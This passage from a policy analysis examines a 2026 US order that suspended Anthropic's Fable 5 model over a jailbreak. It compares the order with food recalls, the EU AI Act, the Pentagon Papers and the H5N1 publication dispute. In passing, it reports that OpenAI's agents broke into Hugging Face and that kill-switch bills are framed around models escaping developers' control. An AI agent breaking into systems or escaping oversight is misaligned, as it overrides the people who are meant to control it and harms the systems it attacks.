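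Under a note that BIS kept in its 2016 rule, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is. How information is shared can therefore matter as much as its content, which gives some legal support to a developer that provides its model's answers but never a copy of the model.

### Bills that would create a clearer power

Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to stop a release when outside assessments show unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Kessler told the House hearing that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". He warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if companies ignored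 the voluntary review. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

The Remote Access Security Act would do the most to fill the gap that the Fable 5 order exposed, because it directly addresses use over the internet. BIS would still need a valid control on the technology before it could restrict access to it, so the act alone would not fix the problems with the two provisions Lutnick cited.

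Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different power in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order leading developers to install ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An opinion article in CyberScoop objected that such switches would not be so simple a fix. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) bases the case for the bill on models that escape their developers' control. Fable 5 had not escaped Anthropic's control, and the company could already turn it off for everyone, though not for foreign nationals alone.

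The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the government the clearest power to hold back a model, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing it. But the Act's review would take place before release, whereas Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak after Fable 5 was public.

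## How do other systems ask first and order second?

American food law requires officials to ask a company for a voluntary recall before they can order one. The EU's AI Act comes close, since it lets officials open a dialogue with a developer before they restrict its model. No such procedure existed in 1971, when the US Attorney General asked the New York Times to stop publishing the Pentagon Papers, or in 2011, when an American advisory board asked scientists to withhold details of bird flu research. In all four cases, the recipient had at least one protection that Anthropic lacked on 12 June: a written threshold, a prompt hearing, a judge or an independent review.

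### Food recalls in the United States

On 4 January 2011, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to order food recalls, in section 423 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Title 21* of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to first find a "reasonable probability" that a food is adulterated, for example with bacteria, or lacks a required allergen warning. The FDA must also find that the food will cause death or serious harm to health in people or animals. The section does not cover infant formula.

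The procedure then has four steps:

1. The FDA gives the company an opportunity to stop distributing the food and recall it. The agency may set a deadline and say how the company should carry out the recall.
2. If the company does not comply, the FDA may order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell its suppliers and customers to do the same.
3. The FDA must offer the company an informal hearing within two days of the order. The company can argue there that the food should stay on the market.
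4. If the FDA still considers removal necessary, it changes the order to require a recall and sets a timetable. If it no longer has adequate grounds, it must cancel or modify the order.

The FDA acknowledges that it must request a voluntary recall before it can order one. The table of contents of its recall manual lists a model letter for each step, so staff do not have to invent a procedure during an emergency. Only the FDA's commissioner may order a recall or cancel one.

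A company can trigger an order without refusing outright if it "does not voluntarily cease distribution" in the time and manner the FDA has set. Under a rule like this, the argument over whether Anthropic had refused to fix Fable 5 would have mattered much less. Because the company kept the model online after the deadline, officials could have issued an order if they had also met the danger threshold.

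The law is weaker on evidence, since it does not specify what the FDA must show the company when it makes the first offer, and the hearing takes place within the agency, not before a judge. But the FDA must announce a recall in a press release that describes the risk. Congress also receives an annual report on how many companies got a formal offer, how many did not comply, and any cases in which no test had confirmed the adulteration. No comparable count exists for AI pause requests.

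### Triangle Pharmanaturals

The FDA issued its first mandatory food recall order in 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, which sold powdered kratom, a plant product. Several of Triangle's products had tested positive for salmonella (Kaur and Ellison, 2018, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*). On 30 March the agency formally offered Triangle the chance to recall its products voluntarily and warned that the FDA could order the company to stop distribution if Triangle did not comply within 24 hours. CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall* reports that Triangle did not answer in time and so lost its chance for a hearing.

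The FDA told state officials that it had issued the order on 2 April, according to CIFOR's *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018), and announced the order publicly the next day. The FDA (2018) said it had acted after the company failed to cooperate with its request. The order covered every Triangle food product containing powdered kratom, although only some had tested positive. An order that broad is easier to defend when the products share an ingredient.

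It was the third time the FDA had started the process but the first time it had needed an order. One order in a little over seven years could mean that companies give way once they receive a formal offer, but three cases are too few to establish that. They also leave out companies that agreed to an informal recall request, which the FDA can make without using section 423. Because Triangle did not respond, the first order did not test the part of the procedure most relevant to Anthropic, a hearing for a company that disputes the danger.

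The comparison with AI is weakest on how officials establish the danger. A laboratory can test a powder for salmonella, and the result does not depend on what other companies sell. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with rival models, with some justification, but nobody would use a similar argument to defend a contaminated powder.

The distinction between stopping distribution and recalling a product also works poorly for AI. The FDA can freeze sales while it hears the company's case and decide later whether customers must return what they have bought. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own servers, so stopping distribution takes the model away from all its users at once. Open models have the opposite problem, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

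### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU has a power specifically for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, the EU's executive body, to "request" that a provider comply with its basic legal duties, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A request under Article 93 of the Act is compulsory despite its name, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary stage comes earlier, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The AI Office can skip this stage, whereas the FDA has to make its offer.

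During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take measures against that risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can offer to change their behaviour. The provider gives up some freedom but learns what it must do to close the matter. Anthropic got less certainty in June, when it made commitments about future models without a published statement of what would satisfy officials.

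Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. Before the Commission can require a provider to reduce such a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not expressly apply that test to withdrawal, the harsher measure, and requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could argue that the Commission should not be able to take a harsher measure on weaker grounds, and a court might well agree, but the drafters could have settled this with a few more words.

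Other parts of the Act give the provider some protection. Article 94 applies the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product checks. Officials must state their exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission can also demand documents before it considers restrictions. According to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the AI Office may also open a dialogue before demanding them. By the time the Commission considers withdrawal, it should therefore have information from the provider as well as its own evaluation.

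The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, so it was not yet in force when officials called Anthropic. No public use of it is known so far, which is unsurprising given that it is only a few months old and especially since it often requires an evaluation first.

Article 93 covers AI models, but the comparison still fails for more practical reasons. The Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market, but the provider could keep serving it elsewhere, where attackers could still use it. The normal response period of ten working days would also suit a slowly emerging risk better than a jailbreak that people can already use. If the Commission uses the exception for urgent cases, a provider might get little more warning than Anthropic did.

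### The Pentagon Papers

On 13 June 1971, the New York Times began publishing articles based on the Pentagon Papers, a top secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg had leaked most of the study to the newspaper, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

The government decided with very little deliberation to ask the *New York Times* to stop publishing the Pentagon Papers. President Nixon agreed to a warning on 14 June, less than ten minutes after learning that the Justice Department was considering a prosecution, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon and John D. Ehrlichman on 14 June 1971*. His Attorney General, John Mitchell, called the warning a "low-key action" in a telephone call (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, *Richard Nixon, Henry A. Kissinger, and John N. Mitchell*).

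Mitchell also told Nixon that the Defense Secretary had given Congress a legal opinion that "it was a violation of the law". The transcript's editors note that the Secretary was reported as saying the leak had violated security regulations. These claims differ because a government employee can break the rules on handling secrets without the newspaper breaking any law.

Mitchell's telegram asked the Times to stop publication. It arrived less than two hours before the first edition with the third article was due to go to press, according to Papers Past's *WAR DOCUMENTS Publication halt requested*, a newspaper report from that week. The Times answered that it "must respectfully decline". It already knew that Mitchell intended to seek an injunction, a court order against further publication, and said that a court should decide the question.

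The next day, Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily barred the Times from publishing more of the material until he could rule on a longer ban. Papers Past's *PENTAGON DOCUMENTS Newspaper attacks ban as unconstitutional* reports that he scheduled arguments for that Friday. The Washington Post then published its own articles, and the government took it to court too. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019) includes documents from both cases.

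On 30 June, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. It held that the government had not met the heavy burden it carries when it tries to stop publication in advance. In *Unearthed Pentagon Papers memos show possible prosecution of press*, Paulson (2022) notes that the Times resumed its series the next day and describes government memos showing that some officials wanted aggressive retaliation against both papers. The newspapers could therefore still face retaliation after defeating the injunction, and that threat might have made them hesitate to refuse.

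The temporary order kept the Times from publishing for 15 days, slightly less than the 18 days that export controls covered Fable 5. In that time, the paper got a final ruling from the Supreme Court. Nixon's officials could not ban the articles by letter, so they had to persuade a judge first. In 2026, the Commerce Department issued a binding order itself, and anyone who objected had to sue afterwards.

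However, the Pentagon Papers are a poor guide to how a court would rule on an AI model. Newspaper articles about a war are among the most strongly protected forms of speech, while offering an AI model may not count as speech. The harms also differ, because officials feared what foreign governments and the public would learn from a history that ended in 1968, whereas a model can carry out new tasks for whoever uses it.

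A ban also does less good once a newspaper has printed a secret, because readers already know it. Withdrawing a hosted model, however, can prevent further misuse even after millions of people have used it. If an AI model is dangerous, officials therefore have a better reason to act after its release than they had after the first Pentagon Papers articles.

### Bird flu research and an American request

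In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) explains that ferrets have respiratory systems similar to those of humans, so the altered virus might also have spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done a similar study. Fouchier planned to publish in *Science* and Kawaoka in *Nature*.

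The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board unanimously recommended leaving out some details of the methods because terrorists or amateurs might copy them. It had never before advised authors to cut sensitive passages, and the researchers accepted the recommendation under protest, according to *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Scientists also voluntarily suspended research that could make the virus more dangerous.

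The World Health Organization brought flu experts and representatives of both journals together in February 2012. They thought a version without the methods would add no value, and preferred full publication after a security review and an effort to explain the research to the public. Dutch ministers were not satisfied, because no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 7 March, they said they expected the researchers and journals to hold off publishing in the meantime. They also pointed out that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required an export licence.

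In March, after reading revised manuscripts, the American board reversed its advice and supported publishing both in full. A third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April, according to KFF's *U.S. Gives Go-Ahead On Publication Of H5N1 Research*.

By then the request had delayed the papers for several months, giving independent experts time to read them in full and change their minds. Outside experts had no comparable chance to study the Fable 5 jailbreak before the June order, although a jailbreak that people can already use leaves less time for review than an unpublished manuscript.

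### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government still would not let Fouchier send his paper to Science without a licence. EU rules control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include certain bird flu viruses and detailed information about how to make them. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer in a letter on 19 April that the manuscript contained such information. According to Enemark, no European government had previously required scientists to get a licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

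The government chose export control partly because it had few alternatives. A presentation on the affair hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, says officials saw a licence as the only instrument available. Officials who want to stop the spread of a dangerous capability may use export law simply because it already exists, even if its drafters had shipments of goods in mind.

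Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reported that Fouchier first said he was prepared to publish without permission. He risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons.

In a parliamentary debate on 19 April, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), one member called the licence requirement scientific censorship. Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for export licences, answered that the government had not banned publication, only export of the manuscript without a licence, and that Fouchier could appeal against the decision on his application. The distinction made little practical difference to Fouchier, because his chosen journal was American. The ESV (2015), a European society of virologists, later wrote that it was still unclear whether he could have published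 in a European journal instead.

Fouchier applied under protest. On 23 April, the government held a meeting of 30 experts where he and Kawaoka could explain their work. Representatives of Science and Nature also attended, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer. The meeting included the security experts whom ministers had missed in February, but it was not meant to reach a conclusion.

Bleker granted the licence four days later. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) said he did so because the American board had given positive advice and the US government had decided to accept it. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June.

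### How the Dutch court case ended

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that his work was basic research, because he was trying to understand how H5N1 spreads between mammals, and that his methods were well known.

On 20 September 2013, a Dutch district court ruled for the government. The judges held that making H5N1 spread through the air was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* adds that the court read the exemptions narrowly and did not think scientists could decide for themselves whether their research qualified.

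The first part of that reasoning is debatable. Scientists often must produce an effect in the laboratory before studying it, so a practical step does not necessarily make research applied. The second part is stronger, because an exemption would mean little if each exporter could decide whether it applied. AI developers would face a similar objection if they alone judged whether a jailbreak was serious.

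Grant's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* reported that the medical center appealed. In 2015, the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. According to The Trench, the court held that the case had no merit because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so the lower court should not have taken it up. The Trench dates the decision to 15 July, and the UNODA presentation to 22 June.

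Fouchier disputed that he needed an export licence but obtained one under protest. The appeal court then treated his licence as a reason not to resolve the dispute, so after more than three years Dutch scientists still did not know whether they needed a licence to publish similar work.

Enemark thinks the Dutch government had too few options. It could grant a licence and allow everyone to read the paper, or refuse and censor it. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let scientists share sensitive findings with selected recipients when officials are unsure whether the benefits of publication outweigh the risks. Staged release applies the same idea to AI models. It is easier to enforce for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules, whereas a scientist who receives a manuscript can pass on a copy.

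The bird flu case is still the closest of the four to Fable 5 in legal form, because officials used export control to restrict information. But Fouchier wanted to send a complete document out of the EU, whereas Anthropic did not send its users a copy of the model. Experts can also read a manuscript's fixed contents from beginning to end. Nobody can read an AI model that way, so testers might examine Fable 5 for weeks and still miss a prompt that elicits dangerous output.

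### Comparing the four procedures

| | Fixed threshold | Disclosed evidence | Time to respond | Review after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls | Yes. The FDA must find a reasonable probability of adulteration or a missing allergen warning, and serious harm. | The public announcement must describe the risk. The law does not specify what the first offer must contain. | The FDA decides. Triangle had 24 hours. | An informal hearing at the FDA within two days of the order |
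| Article 93 | Partly. Risk reduction requires a serious and substantiated concern, but the text sets a vaguer test for withdrawal. | Officials must state their exact grounds. | Normally at least ten working days before a measure, or less if urgent | A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. |
| Pentagon Papers | None for the request. The courts applied a heavy burden of proof to the injunction. | The newspaper already had the secret study, and the government had to justify a ban to judges. | Less than two hours before the presses ran | A judge ruled before any order took effect, and the Supreme Court decided within 16 days of the request. |
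| H5N1 research | None for the American request. The EU's list of controlled items triggered the Dutch licence requirement. | The researchers had written the papers, and the board explained its concern. | Several months | The researchers accepted the request. A Dutch appeal court later declined to rule on the licence. |

The food threshold is the clearest because it covers both how likely the danger is and how serious it would be. The Dutch list was also clear about which viruses it covered, but it established only that Fouchier needed a licence, not whether he would get one. Bleker still had to weigh public health and scientific freedom against the risk of misuse. A threshold based on a model's general capabilities would be limited in the same way. It could show which models deserve review, but not whether a particular jailbreak justifies taking one offline.

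In both publication disputes, the people officials asked to wait already had the dangerous material. The Times could read the Pentagon Papers, and Fouchier knew his own methods better than the board did. They could dispute the government's assessment of the danger, but they knew what information had caused the alarm. When officials rely on intelligence or another company's tests, an AI developer may have to guess what that information is.

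None of the four systems sets a minimum response time for every emergency. Triangle had only 24 hours to respond, but a food company can stop shipments quickly and contest the recall within days. Mitchell gave the Times about as little time as officials gave Anthropic, but missing the deadline only meant that the government went to court, where it had to explain why the articles were dangerous.

The two newspapers also got a clearer answer than Fouchier did, because their refusal forced the government to prove its case immediately. Fouchier complied, and his licence ended the dispute before any court gave a lasting answer. A company with a strong legal case therefore has some reason to refuse, but only if a judge can act quickly, which American export law makes unlikely.

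## Does a refused request make the later order more legitimate?

A refusal can make a later order fairer and easier to accept, but only if the company had a real chance to agree. A refusal can't give officials a legal power they lack. Anthropic's refusal on 12 June did little to legitimise the order that followed, because officials gave the company very little time and nothing in writing, and then ordered something different from what they had requested.

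### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call an order legitimate may mean any of three things:

- **Legal validity:** officials had the power to issue the order and used it as the law requires.
- **Fair procedure:** officials treated the people affected fairly while deciding, whether or not they decided correctly.
- **Acceptance:** the people affected believe officials had the right to decide, and don't obey only because they fear a penalty.

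A refusal matters least to whether the later order is legal. During the Korean War, a government board proposed a wage settlement to prevent a steel strike, and the steel companies rejected it. President Truman then told his Commerce Secretary to seize the mills. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The companies' refusal was a reason for the seizure but did not authorise it. Likewise, the doubts about Commerce Secretary Lutnick's use of export law would be the same however many times Anthropic had refused.

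A refusal can still help officials in court under some laws. American food law allows a recall order only after a company has refused a voluntary recall. Where a law allows a restriction only if milder measures would fail, a refused request is evidence that they would fail. But neither provision Lutnick cited requires officials to make a voluntary request first.

A refusal bears more directly on whether the procedure was fair, because the request is often the company's only chance to respond before the order. The refusal can also make people more or less willing to accept the order, since those who trust the officials see the company as reckless, while those who distrust them see it as resisting a bully.

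### The case for asking first

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of when regulators should move from persuasion to force. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. The regulator starts at the base, moves up only while the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company cooperates.

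Persuasion takes few resources and works on companies that want to do the right thing. Harsher penalties give more calculating companies a reason to listen, and the most severe penalties stop companies that respond to neither persuasion nor fines. Braithwaite later argued that people also see force as more legitimate when regulators have tried persuasion first.

This theory fits the White House's account of 12 June, in which officials begged for hours before turning to export controls. David Sacks summed up the talks as "Dario refused" (New Kerala, 2026). The calls also let Amodei make his case to cabinet members, which he could not have done if the letter had come without warning.

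Officials can also learn something about the danger from a refusal. The same jailbreak is more worrying at a company that will not repair it than at one working on a fix. If an official becomes more willing to issue an order after a refusal, the reason may therefore be the risk rather than wounded pride.

However, the June order skipped most steps of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to have many intermediate penalties, because a regulator with only a drastic penalty will either hesitate to use it or use it too readily. Officials went from telephone calls to a worldwide licence requirement in one afternoon. They could have first tried a written warning, a two-day suspension or identity checks for users who asked about security.

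The theory also usually assumes that the company has broken a rule. There was no published rule on which jailbreaks a developer had to fix or how quickly, so officials were escalating over a disagreement about risk. They followed the theory more closely when they eased the controls in stages as Anthropic cooperated.

### When a refusal proves little

A company that receives a demand without evidence can either comply on trust or refuse. If it refuses, the public learns only that it would not act without evidence. Anthropic was partly in that position, since it knew about Amazon's jailbreak but not what the NSA had added.

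If Anthropic's account is right, the 90-minute deadline was short even for a company that wanted to comply. Even after receiving a binding letter, Anthropic took about three times that long to shut Fable 5 down, though it may have spent part of that time looking for a narrower way to comply.

Officials can also ask for something a company is certain to refuse, such as safeguards nobody can bypass. The company's refusal doesn't show whether it would have made a feasible repair.

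An order may also punish a company for its attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident", which could be a criticism of its safety work or just of its manner. (Whether the order was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's earlier speech is a separate question.)

The terms for lifting an order give some indication of its purpose. Officials concerned about a particular danger should lift the order once that danger is low enough, but officials who want obedience may demand unrelated concessions. Anthropic's commitments about future models did not make Fable 5 safer, so the settlement suggests that officials wanted more influence over the company as well as a fix for Fable 5.

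### Why procedure affects acceptance

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, has studied why people accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts.

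People who felt obliged to obey the law reported breaking it less often, and this sense of obligation predicted their behaviour better than fear of being caught did. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, it depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair. They judged fairness partly by whether they could state their case, whether officials seemed honest and unbiased, and whether anyone could correct a mistake.

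For *Trust in the Law* (2002), Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles about a recent encounter with the police or a court. Fair treatment and trust in the officials' motives were better predictors of willingness to accept the decision than a favourable outcome was.

These surveys relied on self-reports, and people who already respect the law may both obey it and remember officials as fair. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey more. The studies also covered individuals, whereas a company with a valuable product has a financial reason to call any recall unfair.

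Experiments give better evidence of causation, though on a narrower question. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students a work target. Some could give their views before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. A prompt hearing after an emergency order could therefore still improve acceptance of the order, especially if the hearing could change the result.

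Anthropic obeyed the June order the same night but did not accept it. Most of the objections to the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concerned things Tyler's respondents also cared about, such as an open procedure and a decision based on facts. Anthropic had expected a narrow jailbreak, because its plan was to keep jailbreaks narrow or difficult to produce and to catch misuse by monitoring, but officials treated one as an emergency.

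### Six conditions for a meaningful refusal

A refusal should count in favour of a later order only if the request was fair and the order follows from it. The table applies six conditions to the June case.

| Condition | What happened | Did officials meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific request | Officials named the model and wanted it fixed or withdrawn. Anthropic's sources mention only withdrawal. | Mostly, but they had no agreed standard for a fix. |
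| Shared evidence | Officials described the jailbreak verbally. Anthropic had Amazon's report but not the NSA's assessment. | Partly |
| Time to answer | Anthropic describes a 90-minute deadline. The letter came less than four and a half hours after that call. | No |
| Stated reasons | Lutnick cited his legal authority and a risk of foreign military use, but gave no supporting facts. | Partly |
| Independent review | Other departments did not review the letter, and the law exempts most export decisions from ordinary court review. | No |
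| An order that matches the request | Officials asked for a withdrawal. Lutnick restricted access by foreign nationals. | No |

If officials think attackers may already be using a jailbreak, they can't wait weeks for a panel of experts. They can justify postponing a review, but they should still hold one. Anthropic's technical staff did meet officials that weekend, though they were trying to persuade the same administration that had issued the order.

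Evidence and time matter most to whether the refusal is meaningful, because a company needs both to make an informed choice. Reasons and review matter more to the legitimacy of the order itself. An official could give the company evidence, time and reasons and still issue an order that nobody can check.

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked about several of the same conditions. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked how long officials waited between first raising their concern and issuing the order. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it, and who could restore access. They asked for answers by 26 June, and Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 that day.

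### Why restrict only foreign nationals?

Officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, but Lutnick's order, as written, let the company keep serving every American. It would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while barring a Canadian hospital from using the model.

The simplest explanation is that export law, which covers only foreign people, was the quickest tool available. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The requests earlier that day support the claim about motive. Nobody has published evidence that officials knew Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, although this was not hard to guess.

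If Transformer is right, the order matched the request in practice, but officials did not give their real reason for it. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the same department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation seemed contrived. The case is a useful guide to fairness, because people cannot contest a reason that officials keep to themselves. It is a weaker guide to how a judge would have ruled on Fable 5, because the law it relied on does not cover most export decisions.

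Officials may instead have worried mainly about Chinese access to Mythos, which Albergotti noted could let China copy the model. This would explain why the order focused on foreign nationals and why it covered Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

But Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak, which is different from refusing to keep out foreign spies. By its account, nobody raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. The company already blocked users in China, according to Tom's Hardware, and had quickly cut off a foreign customer when officials asked.

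Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not separate its users. The administration could argue that it ordered less than it had asked for, which usually counts in a government's favour, but the loss of access for all users makes that argument unpersuasive. Sacks also says the request gave Anthropic the option of fixing the jailbreak, whereas under Lutnick's order a fix would not by itself have ended the licence requirement.

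A better match would have been an order to suspend public access to Fable 5 until Anthropic blocked the technique, with a date for review. It would have been formally harsher on Americans but no harsher in practice. It would also have spared the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. But the Commerce Department probably had no legal authority to issue such an order.

### Officials, companies and outside experts

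Sacks defended the order partly by accusing Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had called Mythos dangerous and asked for regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak that gave people access to the same abilities. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic's judgement about the jailbreak, but a weaker answer to the complaint about procedure, because the company had asked for a process set out in law, not a sudden letter.

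Sacks's position was not entirely consistent either. By August he was complaining that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He had defended a licence requirement for one company and then mocked a permanent licensing system for all of them. He could say that he wanted government to step in only when something went wrong, but companies would then have to guess what officials will consider wrong.

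On 14 June, cybersecurity professionals sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than a hundred people signed it, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders and created uncertainty in the market "without any real risk to justify it". Signatories who had not read Amazon's paper could not rule out the risk. However, SecurityWeek reports that the signatories also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future. That request would be reasonable even if the jailbreak was dangerous.

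Others worried about the effect on business. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said that removing the best American models from foreign use so "arbitrarily and abruptly" contradicted the government's own AI export programme, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the administration was balancing innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a "one-off". The request to OpenAI two weeks later made that less likely, although officials did not issue another order.

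Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, predicted that companies would compete for "political favors" instead of customers. He is concerned about fairness between companies as well as efficiency. Without a published standard, a developer on good terms with the White House may get an informal request in a situation where another developer would get an order.

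Foreign customers had no say in the order, although it was aimed at them. Nolan reports that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries for technology. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. Neither man's argument depends on whether Anthropic refused a request, because a foreign customer, such as a hospital in Lyon, would lose its model either way.

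Most published support for the intervention was conditional. Transformer accepted that private companies should not decide alone which risks society bears, and that a licensing system might be necessary. But it called the June order "the worst version of one", because officials had acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, opposed restricting Mythos for now but told Bloomberg Government that future models might be capable of more serious harm.

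### Congress

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, came closest to endorsing the order. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, he said the administration was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a national security matter, but that its response should not put American companies, allies or defenders at a disadvantage. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, objected that political appointees were making decisions that belonged to experts and leaving companies to guess how to comply.

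Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic, and he wanted to see the basis for what he called a "pretty extreme" step. Republican Senator Mike Rounds withheld judgement until he was briefed. Neither had enough information to say whether the order was justified. An administration that wants its orders accepted could at least brief the senators who oversee cybersecurity when it issues one.

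The objections continued after Fable 5 returned. At the July hearing, Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, while Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the export agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, S&P Global reported. In August, five Democratic senators wrote that "even justifiable interventions" can do wider harm if officials decide opaquely and unpredictably, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. They also criticised the administration for being too passive when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

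The senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price nearly doubled during the controls. That is suggestive, but share prices move for many reasons. A better test would be whether customers switched and stayed.

### What the public thought

The best-timed poll is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The polling company questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It reported these results:

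| Question | Government | Companies | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | 56% |
| Who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety? | 49% | 15% | 35% |

People who chose a side in the Fable 5 dispute preferred the government by at least two to one, but most people did not know enough about it to have an opinion. Only 9% had used Claude in the past month, so few had lost anything because of the order.

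In the same poll, 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". The question did not specify how serious the risk must be or who would decide that it exists. Support was higher, at 89%, for independent review before release and for publishing safety test results. Many respondents therefore wanted both the power to block a model and the kind of checks that were missing in June. The pollsters did not ask whether a company's refusal should matter.

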